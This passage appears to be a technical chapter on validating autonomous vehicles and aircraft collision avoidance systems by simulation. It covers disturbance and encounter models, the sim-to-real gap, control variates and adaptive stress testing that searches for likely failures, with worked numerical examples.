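Most simulators combine recorded and simulated elements. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a range of replay methods. In the simplest, a new driving program processes a recorded scene without affecting it. In the most complex, the recording supplies the starting point, simulated road users react to the program, and the computer regenerates the sensor data as the scene changes.

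### How a small error in the model grows

Suppose the simulator uses a standard deviation of 5 metres for the detection distance, but the true value is 6. The stopping distance of 38.6 metres is then 3.57 standard deviations below the mean detection distance instead of 4.29, and the true failure probability is about 178 in a million instead of 9. Setting the standard deviation one metre too low therefore makes the simulator underestimate the failure probability by a factor of about twenty.

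Errors elsewhere in the simulator can do as much damage:

| What the simulator missed | Distance needed to stop | True failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6 m | 9 |
| Detection distance has a standard deviation of 6 m, not 5 | 38.6 m | 178 |
| Software takes 0.7 s to react, not 0.5 | 42.6 m | 245 |
| Brakes deliver 6 m/s², not 7 | 43.3 m | 430 |
| In 1 approach in 100, heavy rain cuts the mean detection distance to 45 m | 38.6 m | 1,000 |

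An error in the standard deviation would be hard to notice in ordinary driving. The car detects the obstacle from less than 55 metres in 16% of approaches if the standard deviation is 5 metres, and in 20% if it is 6 metres. A simulator can therefore reproduce everyday behaviour quite well and still be badly wrong about rare failures.

More measurements reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. If thirty measured detection distances have a standard deviation of 5 metres, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 4.0 to 6.7 metres at 95% confidence, and the failure probability anywhere from 1 in 27 million to 1 in 1,400. With a thousand measurements, the failure probability would be between 4 and 21 in a million. Even that range is valid only if the distances are normally distributed, and in the rain example they aren't.

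### Traffic learned from radar

Lincoln Laboratory's *encounter model* is a disturbance model for air traffic. It generates what two aircraft do in the last minute or so before they meet, assuming that air traffic control and other protections have failed to keep them apart. Testers need generated encounters because near mid-air collisions are too rare for recordings to contain enough of them.

The laboratory collected about a year of data from 130 radars across the United States and found roughly 1,600 encounters a day that were close enough to involve a collision avoidance system and had at least one aircraft in contact with air traffic control. The data set grew to 427,367 encounters, compared with 1,683 for an earlier American model that the research organisation MITRE first developed in 1984.

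When a controller directs the aircraft, their movements are related because the controller may already have turned one away from the other. The laboratory built a *correlated* model of such encounters from recorded pairs of aircraft. For aircraft that fly visually without a controller, it built an *uncorrelated* model from individual tracks, starting with 74,000 flight hours recorded in one winter week and one summer week. The simulator then brings two such aircraft together at random.

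Both models use a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a model of which quantities depend directly on which others from one time step to the next. In the uncorrelated model, an aircraft's next vertical speed depends on its current vertical speed, its altitude layer and the class of airspace. The team filled in the tables of probabilities by counting. For example, if aircraft in a given layer and class were level at 100 time steps and still level at the next step in 97 of those cases, the table entry would be 0.97. To generate an encounter, the computer draws a starting state and then draws each later step from these tables.

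The number of dependencies has to suit the amount of data. With no dependencies, the network needs only 16 parameters, but it treats a climb and a turn as unrelated. With every possible dependency, it needs 7,651,840, and most of them would be estimated from few or no observations. Each candidate network received a score that rewards fit to the radar data and penalizes complexity, and the best one had 9,296 parameters.

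Earlier models allowed each aircraft at most one vertical manoeuvre and one turn. The radar tracks showed that aircraft often make several, and these are hard for a collision avoidance system to follow. The older models therefore left out some of the most demanding encounters, so any test that used them would have been too easy.

The Lincoln model leaves out most balloons, gliders and ultralights, because radar tracks them poorly. The team also excluded formation flights, military and other special-use airspace, and approaches to closely spaced parallel runways from the correlated data. ACAS X later issued too many advisories on those parallel approaches.

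An encounter model also goes out of date as traffic changes. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) cites a second version of the correlated model from 2018 and an update from March 2021. New kinds of aircraft are harder to model because they have no traffic to record. In *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* (2024), Weinert, Edwards and colleagues instead build flight models for small drones from open-source data. Where there are no data, as may be the case for planned air taxis, Katz and colleagues note that modellers have to rely on expert knowledge.

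### Noise set as an upper limit

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, worked with engineers from the trucking company Torc Robotics to test commercial software for self-driving trucks. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. The main disturbance is sensor error, which the simulator adds by shifting the position at which the truck perceives that vehicle at each time step. Real sensor errors are skewed, expensive to measure and different for every set of hardware, so instead of measuring them, the team chose a noise model to serve as an upper limit on the errors the sensors may make.

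The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance:

σ along the road = 0.02x + 1

σ across the road = 0.00625y + 0.2

Here x and y are the distances to the other vehicle along and across the road. If both are in metres, the position of a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side has a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road and about 0.23 metres across it.

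If the truck is safe enough under the limit, it should be safe enough with any sensor that meets the limit, so the developer can change suppliers without repeating the study. In the braking example, a developer could specify a standard deviation of at most 6 metres and calculate 178 failures in a million when the true figure was 9. The overestimate wouldn't matter if 178 were acceptable, but otherwise the developer might spend months fixing a car that already met the target.

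Someone still has to test the real sensors to show that they meet the limit, and the argument is unsupported until then. This testing is easier than measuring a whole distribution.

Limiting the size of each error is also not enough if real errors persist from one reading to the next. The truck study's model draws a new error at every step, so errors tend to cancel out. At 50 metres, the average of a hundred errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A badly aligned sensor that is always off by 1.5 metres in the same direction stays within one standard deviation on every single reading, but an average error that large is practically impossible in the model. Such a sensor could appear to meet the specification and still be more dangerous than the simulated noise.

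The noise model also only shifts the other vehicle's position. It leaves out other sensor errors, such as missing the vehicle for two seconds or detecting two vehicles where there is one. Warner and colleagues' claim that a compliant sensor should be at least as safe as the simulation is therefore plausible for ordinary position errors but unproved for missed or duplicated vehicles. The collisions they found show weaknesses in the driving software, but the frequency of those collisions is not an estimate of how often real trucks would crash.

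### Worlds generated by a learned model

A *learned world model* is a neural network that generates what a scene will look like after each action. Google DeepMind trained one, Genie 3, on a large collection of videos, and Waymo (2026) adapted it to driving by training it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the simulated scene with driving commands, a layout of roads and other road users, or a written description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and an elephant.

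The model can also simulate what would have happened if the car had acted differently in a recorded drive. Older methods reconstruct a scene from its recording, so their images break down when the simulated car leaves the real car's path and needs views that no camera captured. Waymo says its model stays realistic in such cases. The model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded.

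Waymo's announcement contains many demonstrations but no measurements of how closely the generated data match real data. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company expects the model to help it expand to more markets, so such measurements would be useful to anyone judging that expansion. Waymo should be able to make them for common scenes, because it has nearly 200 million miles of autonomous driving to compare with. It could check whether its software makes the same decisions on generated data as it did on the road. The rare scenes for which a world model is most useful are also the hardest to check. For example, there is probably no lidar recording to compare with the generated elephant.

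A world model also does not supply a disturbance model. An engineer can use it to generate a flooded street, but not to learn how often streets flood. If the driving software crashes the car in 3 of 1,000 generated scenes, the developer can study those three failures, but can't calculate a real-world failure rate without estimating how common such scenes are.

### Matching simulated runs with real ones

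*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It causes *false confidence* if it hides failures that would happen on the road, and *false alarms* if it produces failures that would not. False confidence is worse because it can get people killed, while false alarms waste engineers' time. The overall rate of agreement between simulation and reality can hide false confidence. For example, if a car fails once in 100 real tests, a simulator in which it never fails agrees with reality 99% of the time.

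The most direct check is to run the same situation in the simulator and in the real world. Katz and colleagues report that during the development of ACAS Xa, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to update and validate their simulation tools. The tests also revealed performance problems in the system. Later, airline pilots flew with it for nine months in normal operations, which showed that the software for tracking other aircraft needed adjusting. But the scripted encounters had to keep the aircraft safely apart at all times, so they did not test the simulator on the dangerous encounters its users rely on it for.

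*Calibration* means adjusting a simulator's constants until its output matches measurements. If a car braking from 20 m/s on a test track stops in 30 metres, the engineer sets the simulator's deceleration to 20²/(2 × 30) ≈ 6.67 m/s². The simulator will now reproduce that test, but this is weak evidence that it is accurate, because the engineer chose the constant to fit the result. Predicting a new test is a better check. From 15 m/s, the simulated car stops in 15²/(2 × 6.67) ≈ 16.9 metres. If the real car needs 20 metres, the simulator's braking formula is wrong, because no single deceleration matches both tests.

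To check the model of a random quantity, engineers need to compare its whole distribution with real measurements. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest difference between the share of real measurements below some value and the share the model predicts. With 1,000 measurements, the difference must exceed about 4.3 percentage points before the test rejects the model at the usual 5% level. The heavy rain in the braking example changes the shares by at most 0.9 percentage points, so a model that leaves it out would almost always pass, even though it understates the failure probability by a factor of more than a hundred. The test would need around 25,000 measurements to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Engineers can do better by measuring detection distance separately in rain, but only if they suspect that rain matters.

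When the simulator and the real world disagree, engineers have to find out which part of the simulator is responsible. One way is to replace simulated parts with real ones. For example, a real steering computer can receive simulated inputs, or a real car can drive on an empty track among virtual vehicles. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) used a small-scale vehicle with a camera and lidar to compare four setups, from software running entirely in simulation to fully real driving. The comparison separates errors in how the vehicle moves, in what it perceives and in how it behaves overall. The tests took place indoors, and the 2026 survey cautions that results from scaled vehicles do not automatically carry over to full-size ones.

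Testing components separately can help too. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Anthony Corso describes it as the most exciting direction for validation, because knowing how each component fails can support conclusions about the whole system. The braking table shows why component errors need to be traced through to the whole system, since an error of just 0.2 seconds in reaction time can considerably change the failure rate.

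Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 76% try to reduce the gap, and 94% report some validation or measurement. But only 61, about a quarter, report more than one of the following: how well the sensor data match, how the driving software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. If a study reports only that its images are more realistic, readers can't tell whether the software drives any differently. Even the 61 studies don't necessarily show which discrepancies change the result of a test.

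The gap can also make the worse of two systems look better in simulation. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls this change in ranking a "performance flip" and includes computing delays among the causes. Suppose a new program for the braking car detects obstacles from 62 metres on average instead of 60. In a simulator that gives both programs a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the new one fails 1.4 times in a million and the old one 9 times. If the new program takes 0.7 seconds on the car's own computer, it actually fails 51 times in a million, and a developer who relied on the simulator has chosen the worse program.

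### A few real tests and many simulated ones

If a simulator is imperfect but its errors are fairly consistent, a small number of real tests can correct a large number of simulated ones. Luo and colleagues do this with *control variates*, a standard statistical technique. They run n scenarios both on the road and in simulation, and k more in simulation only. If F is the real result, G is the simulated result of the same scenario, and G′ is the result of a scenario with no real counterpart, the estimate is

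average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + average of βG′ over the k extra runs

where β is a number that controls how much weight the simulator gets.

Suppose we are measuring the smallest gap to the car ahead. In 100 paired scenarios, it averages 4.2 metres on the road and 4.8 in simulation. In 10,000 further simulated scenarios, it averages 5.0. With β = 1, the estimate is 4.2 − 4.8 + 5.0 = 4.4 metres. This corrects for the simulator overstating the gap by 0.6 metres and for the 100 paired scenarios being slightly harder than usual.

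With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. If ρ is 0.9, then 207 paired tests and 10,000 simulated ones are as precise as 1,000 real tests. If ρ is 0.5, the method needs 768 paired tests. A useless simulator has no correlation with reality and gives no advantage, but it does no harm either, because the best β is then zero.

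In tests on driving data and a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues found that this method left less uncertainty than real data alone. They could also raise the correlation by training a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scenario, but the pairs used to train the model can't be reused in the estimate. The extra simulated scenarios must come from the same distribution as the real ones, so adding a collection of particularly dangerous scenes will bias the result.

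The method suits averages, and the paper leaves rare events as a separate problem. A thousand real approaches by the braking car will almost certainly contain no collision. Every F and the measured correlation are then zero, so the simulated runs drop out of the estimate and the tester is left with the 3/n bound.

### A policy tested on the model that produced it

In 2008, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed using the encounter models to derive collision avoidance logic as well as to test it, an approach later developed in ACAS X. They warned that the logic's quality depends strongly on the models' accuracy. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) examines the risk that the model does not adequately represent the real world.

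Optimisation makes this danger worse because it favours policies that the model overrates. Suppose a designer compares ten policies that each have a true failure rate of 100 in a million, and the model's estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of three. The designer chooses the policy with the lowest estimate, which will usually be around 18 in a million. More simulations on the same model will give about the same number. A second model with unrelated errors is as likely to give an estimate above 100 as below it, because the designer did not use it to choose the policy.

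The simplified ACAS X logic that stays silent in the last five seconds is an example of this problem. The harm from that silence would show up in a test that includes faster pilots, but not in one where every pilot takes five seconds to respond.

A second model helps only where its errors differ from those of the first. Europe's encounter model is adapted from the American one, so the two may share some errors. The ACAS X team's recorded encounters do not depend on a model of how traffic behaves, but TCAS had issued an alert in each of them, so some of the manoeuvres were probably responses to the alert. Sybert Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, points out that validation studies have relied heavily on large sets of encounters but have given only limited attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots. If two tests assume the same ideal pilot, changing the encounter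 model will not reveal the errors caused by that assumption.

### Hazards that nobody put in the simulator

All these checks compare the simulator with something that somebody thought to measure. Suppose a share u of real approaches involves a condition that the simulator can't represent, and the car fails in those approaches with probability q. The true failure probability is

P(fail) = (1 − u) × P(fail in conditions the simulator covers) + u × q

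If one approach in 10,000 involves a condition missing from the simulator, and the car fails in half of those, that adds 50 failures per million approaches to the 9 that the simulator predicts. Running more simulations makes the estimate of 9 more precise but doesn't reveal the other 50. A search algorithm can't find them either, since no combination of the simulator's disturbances produces them. Lee and colleagues searched for failures in ACAS X prototypes using a simulator with a noiseless sensor model, so they could not have found a near mid-air collision caused by a noisy altitude reading.

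Sifakis and Harel (2022) raise a broader objection in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* to the idea that a low failure rate per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety. They argue that "not all simulated miles are equally effective". For ordinary software, testers can measure *coverage*, such as the share of the code that their tests have run. Sifakis and Harel see no clear equivalent for an autonomous vehicle, because nobody has a complete list of requirements and situations to measure the tests against. They still consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to validate a whole system.

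The best reply to this objection is that a disturbance model relates simulated miles to real ones. If the simulator draws situations as often as they occur on the road, a simulated mile counts as a real one. If it draws dangerous situations more often, the tester can correct for that by weighting the results. Coverage then means the total probability of the situations tested, which matters more than their number. This reply holds only as far as the model's probabilities are right, and it fails for situations the model leaves out, because the model gives those a probability of zero.

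Sifakis and Harel suggest grouping situations that should be equivalent and testing one from each group. For example, situations where three cars follow each other in a lane at similar speeds and distances could form one group. This works well for traffic rules but is riskier for perception, where a white truck against a bright sky may be much harder to detect than a dark one in the same position. The groups also cover only the kinds of situation that someone has described.

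Developers can at least use road data to estimate how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If a developer logs 200,000 approaches and ten kinds of condition appear only once, the chance that the next approach brings a new kind is about 10 in 200,000, or 50 in a million. That is far too high for a developer who wants to show fewer than 10 failures in a million and has to assume that any new condition could cause one. But it does give the developer a measurement of u without waiting for a crash. The result depends on how finely the developer sorts the conditions, and it assumes that the roads stay much the same and that the car's sensors detect what is new, since an object they miss will not appear in the log.

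## Search for likely failures with reinforcement learning

A simulator can only produce failures its model allows, and random runs rarely produce even those. The braking car collides about once in 110,000 simulated approaches, and a detailed simulator can take minutes per run. Testers therefore let an algorithm choose the disturbances and learn from each run which disturbances bring the system closer to failure.

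### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the total

In their survey, Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. As before, x is a sequence of disturbances, p(x) is its likelihood, and f(x) is the resulting run.

| Task | What the tester wants | Answer for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x for which f(x) fails | Detection at 20 metres, for example |
| Most likely failure | The failing x with the highest p(x) | Detection at just under 38.6 metres |
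| Failure probability | The total probability of every failing x | 9 in a million |

The answer to one task may not help with another. Detection at 20 metres is eight standard deviations below the mean, so unlikely that a designer would learn little from it. The most likely failure is more useful, but it does not give the total probability of failure. Suppose a car has two faults. The first is triggered by only one sequence of disturbances, which has a probability of 1 in a million. The second is triggered by any of 10,000 sequences, each with a probability of 1 in a billion. A search for the most likely failure finds the first fault, but the second causes ten times as many accidents.

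Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This bound applies to each failing sequence separately, so the total likelihood of failure can be higher.

### Two earlier kinds of search

One way to falsify a system is to minimise robustness, the signed margin by which a run avoids failure. *Simulated annealing*, for example, starts with a random disturbance sequence, changes it slightly and runs the simulator again. If robustness falls, the algorithm keeps the new sequence. If robustness rises by Δ, it keeps the new sequence with probability exp(−βΔ). With β = 1, it keeps 37% of changes that raise robustness by 1 metre and 0.7% of those that raise it by 5 metres. Accepting these occasional increases helps the search move on when every small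 change makes the run safer but a very different sequence would cause a crash.

Such optimisers need only one number per run, so they work with almost any simulator. However, they treat the whole sequence as one long list of numbers, so an optimiser that has found a dangerous first twenty seconds has no direct way to keep them and explore different endings, even though the number of possible sequences multiplies with every extra second.

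*Rapidly-exploring random trees*, which come from robot motion planning, build on partial runs. The algorithm grows a tree of simulator states from the starting state. In each round, it picks a random target from the possible states, finds the closest state in the tree, and applies a disturbance there that moves the simulation towards the target. The tree gradually spreads through the states that the simulator can reach.

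The difficulty is deciding which state is "closest" to a random point. The state of an aircraft encounter includes altitudes, turn rates and the advisory in force, and there is no obvious way to decide whether 100 feet of altitude is a bigger difference than one degree per second of turn. Lee and colleagues also note that the method has to operate directly on the simulator's state, which is impossible if part of that state is hidden. And if the system can reach only a small part of the state space, most of the random points are unreachable.

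### The reward that defines adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) looks for the most likely failure, and builds it one step at a time. Let sₜ be the simulator's state at step t and xₜ the disturbance at that step. The problem is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1})

subject to s_T being a failure

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards and has no direct way to impose the constraint. Lee and colleagues therefore put the whole problem into a reward with three parts:

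| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step before the end | log p(xₜ \| sₜ) |
| At the end, if the run failed | a fixed bonus, R_E |
| At the end, if it did not | −d, where d is the miss distance |

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding up the step rewards gives the logarithm of the product in the first formula. Because the logarithm is increasing, the run with the largest product also has the largest sum among failing runs, which all receive the same bonus. Lee and colleagues justify this last step of their derivation by the "convexity of the logarithm function", but the logarithm is concave, and the step doesn't depend on its curvature.

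The bonus has to be large enough to make any failure score higher than a safe run. Suppose the braking car's sensor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, or every 2 metres, starting 60 metres from the obstacle, and each reading has a 10% chance of missing it. The car can stop in time if it detects the obstacle from at least 40 metres away, so a crash requires eleven misses in a row. The log-likelihood of that run is 11 × ln 0.1 = −25.3. If the first reading succeeds, the log-likelihood is ln 0.9 = −0.1 and the car stops 21.4 metres short. Subtracting that distance gives a total of −21.5. The safe run would therefore score higher than the crash unless the bonus were above 3.8.

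In general, R_E must exceed the best total of any safe run minus the log-likelihood of the most likely failure. The tester knows neither number in advance, and the required bonus also depends on the units. If distance were measured in feet, the safe run would score −70.3 and the crash would score higher even without a bonus. Testers therefore usually choose a very large bonus or a very large penalty for finding no failure.

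The penalty includes the miss distance to speed up the search. Without it, every safe run would receive the same penalty, and the algorithm could not distinguish a near miss from a run that was never dangerous.

The result also depends on the disturbance model. If misses are independent, the crash has a probability of 1 in 100 billion. But real sensors often miss an object repeatedly for the same reason. If one miss raises the chance of the next to 50%, the same crash has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, which is ten million times as high. A search under the first model could easily rank this crash below others that are in fact much rarer.

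### A search that controls only the random seeds

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave Lee and colleagues its ACAS X prototypes as compiled programs, whose internal state the researchers could not read or reset. Reinforcement learning normally needs that state, so they used the simulator's random number generator to work around the problem.

Such a generator is a formula that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same numbers. At each step, the search algorithm picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from its own disturbance model. The simulator then moves forward one step and returns the likelihood of that step, the miss distance, and whether a failure has occurred. To return to an earlier state, the algorithm restarts the simulator and replays the same seeds, so it can use the list of seeds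 in place of the hidden state.

The algorithm is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each round simulates one complete run:

1. Starting from the first step, the algorithm follows seeds it has tried before. At each state it may add a new seed if it has tried fewer than kN^α there, where N is the number of visits to that state. With the settings for ACAS X, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a hundred visits allow about 25 different seeds.
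2. If it may not add one, it picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Here Q is the average total reward that has followed this seed, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, and c controls how much it explores.
3. On reaching a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds that state and finishes the run with random seeds.
4. It uses the rewards from the run to update the averages along the path.

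With c = 100 and 100 visits, a seed that the algorithm has tried 25 times gets an exploration bonus of 43, and a seed tried once gets 215. The algorithm therefore chooses the second seed unless its average reward is at least 172 lower than the first's. The algorithm also keeps a separate record of the best run so far, because that run often comes from the random part of a round, which the tree does not store.

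The method can test software whose internals are hidden, but all the randomness in the simulator must come from the generator that the algorithm controls. Otherwise, replaying the seeds will not reproduce the same run. The simulator must also report how likely each step was.

Seeds with similar numbers can produce unrelated disturbances. Seed 4,001 may produce a sharp turn and seed 4,002 a gentle climb, so the algorithm can't improve a promising disturbance by changing its seed slightly. It can only keep the seeds that worked and try others.

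### Tests on ACAS X prototypes

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations for their two-aircraft tests from the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model and searched each one with 2,000 simulated runs of up to 50 seconds. Both aircraft carried the system and had noise-free sensors. Both pilots always obeyed advisories, responding five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. The search controlled the pilots' turns and speed at all times, and all of their flying when no advisory was in force. It found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of the 100 situations.

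In one of them, the system told an aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the aircraft started its climb from below the other. The system reversed the advisory, but the pilot's delay again made the response too late, and the NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. In other cases, an aircraft turned unusually fast, or a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory before obeying it. Sometimes an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards the other just as they were about to pass.

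Lee and colleagues think the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than in the model, because real pilots receive a traffic alert before the first advisory, which the simulator did not include. The developers could make the system intervene earlier in such cases, but then it would also issue more alerts in ordinary traffic.

In the three-aircraft tests, the aircraft started on a circle and headed for its centre. With 1,000 runs for each situation, the search found NMACs in 25 of the 100 situations. Several came from a fault in how the systems coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages to decide which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly around it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, so they all hold the same vertical rate and converge without gaining any separation.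 The developers already knew about this problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it.

Lee and colleagues also gave random sampling the same computing time as the tree search on the two-aircraft situations. Random sampling found no NMACs at any of the time limits they tried, while the tree search found more as the limit increased. (They also adapted the search to look for failures that occur in one version of a system but not in another.)

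The 18% measures how often the algorithm succeeded, not an accident rate. The starting situations came from a distribution that makes an NMAC likely, and the search then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause one. A good search on the braking car would succeed in 100% of approaches, because a late detection is always possible, even though the car fails only 9 times in a million.

The likelihoods are also easy to misread as probabilities. Lee and colleagues give the NMAC at 36 seconds a value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is a probability density. A density has to be multiplied by the width of a range of values to give a probability, so its size depends on the units. If each of the 36 one-second steps involved one random speed in feet per second, switching to metres per second would make each density 3.28 times as large and the product of all 36 about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ times as large. The value for the same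 encounter would then be about 20, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1.

A density is still useful for ranking runs that start from the same situation and have the same length. It is less reliable for comparing different encounters, because a longer run multiplies more factors and the density doesn't include how likely the starting situation was.

### Neural networks and implausible failures

A neural network can choose the disturbances directly instead of choosing seeds. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tests this on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The network receives the position and speed of each pedestrian relative to the car. It outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the program draws each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. After each batch of runs, the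 training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-reward disturbances more likely. Since similar disturbances have similar effects, the network can refine a failure gradually, which the tree search can't do with seeds.

| Situation | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Best reward, tree search | Best reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
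| One pedestrian, starting farther back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The network found better failures in all three situations. The tree search left small, needless sensor errors throughout its runs because a single seed sets every disturbance at once. Without those errors, its best reward in the first situation would have been −71, close to the network's −62.

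The difference in speed is less clear. Koren and colleagues claim that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that the tree search did, but in the second situation it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average number of steps in a tree search by 100, to represent how many were needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 18,500 steps to find a collision in the second situation, far fewer than the network. It took 4.9 million and 16 million in the other two, where the network was still about 6 and 16 times faster. Even these figures aren't fully comparable, since the tree search's count stops at a collision, while the network's includes the steps it took to settle on a good one.

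The reward in this study also shows how little plausibility can influence a search. It subtracts 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end. For the paths in the table, it subtracts between 2 and 161 points for the implausibility of the entire path. Until the search finds a collision, bringing the pedestrian 16 centimetres closer raises the reward as much as switching from the least to the most plausible of these paths. Plausibility matters only once the search has collisions to compare, so a search that stops soon after its first collision may return an implausible one.

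The measure of plausibility also has a problem. Koren and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with −log(1 + M), where M is the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its average. The penalty is 2.4 for one disturbance of 10 standard deviations and 6.9 in total for ten disturbances of 1 standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, the log-likelihood drops by 50 in the first case and by only 5 in the second. The substitute therefore penalizes a single violent jolt less than a series of ordinary errors, although the jolt is far less likely.

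The simplest remedy is to use the true log-likelihood, as recommended in the 2020 formulation, and to continue the search after the first failure. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a cost function in which the tester sets the weight on likelihood directly. With either approach, the tester should recalculate the likelihood of each failure before showing that failure to a designer. The trucking study by Warner and colleagues compares this kind of search with others on commercial software.

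### Finding more than one kind of failure

A search that has found one failure tends to keep finding the same one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used tree search to find 25 failures in a scenario where two cars approach a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. In all 25, the first car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to the car.

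To get more variety, they replaced the fixed reward for a failure with one that grows with its distance from the failures already found. They divide each path into n segments, take the centre of each segment, and average the distances between matching centres:

D = (1/n) × Σ (distance between the two paths' i-th centres)

With the same number of search rounds, the 25 failures then included 4 in which the first car braked too little for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car followed the first too closely. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. Because the search now weighs novelty against likelihood, its best result may no longer be the most likely failure. Two paths can also be far apart on the road but result from the same software mistake.

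### Whose fault the crash is

In two of the three crosswalk situations that Koren and colleagues tested, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road.

Corso and colleagues brought blame into the reward with *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. For a car behind another road user moving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

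d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

or zero if that is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds, ρ is the response time and a is the most the rear car may accelerate before it responds. The rear car must then brake at b₁ or harder, and b₂ is the hardest the one in front can brake. For the braking car with a = 0 and a stationary obstacle, d is the familiar 38.6 metres. When the distance falls below d, the car has to respond within ρ, and RSS classes any step where it doesn't as improper.

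The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the share of steps with improper driving exceeds a threshold. With the ordinary reward, the most common collisions involved no improper driving by the car. With the new reward, every collision involved some, and in most it took up more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping.

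The threshold can also exclude real failures. Suppose the braking car detects an obstacle at 35 metres. Under RSS it should start to brake 28.6 metres away, but it starts at 25 metres, so its driving is improper for only 0.18 seconds, or about 3% of a run that begins 100 metres away. A threshold of 10% would exclude this crash, even though the car detected the obstacle 25 metres later than usual.

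A more direct test is whether a good driver would have crashed too. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) take their standard from the "careful and competent" driver described in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. When their system, CARS, produces a collision, they rerun the encounter with a computer model of this driver in place of the car's software, while the other vehicle repeats its path exactly. If the model avoids the collision, they attribute the original crash to the car's software.

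CARS has a neural network learn realistic vehicle movements from recorded traffic, then uses reinforcement learning to steer one nearby vehicle into conflict with the car. It can switch to another vehicle as the traffic changes. Xiao and colleagues compared it with three other generators on urban driving data:

| Generator | Collisions that the reference driver avoids | Time steps with physically implausible motion |
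|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Rule-based interception | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The choice of reference driver changes the result. A Japanese model avoids 79.7% of the CARS collisions and an RSS driver avoids 97.1%. All three models avoid 73.8% of the collisions, and 2.2% are avoided by none of them. The main reference driver avoids only 57.5% of the collisions in German roundabout traffic, possibly because it can brake but not steer. With a braking-only reference driver, a collision can therefore be excused even when the software should have steered away. Another weakness is that the other vehicle stays on a fixed path, as in tests on recorded drives.

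Xiao and colleagues say that CARS optimises for attributable collisions, but the reward formula in their main text has no term for attribution. It rewards the other vehicle for approaching, closing in from the side and hitting the car, and penalises it for taking too long. The high share of attributable collisions may therefore come from the gradual approach, which leaves a good driver time to brake. The formula also has no term for likelihood, so CARS can find crashes that a careful driver would have avoided, but it doesn't rank them by how often they would happen.

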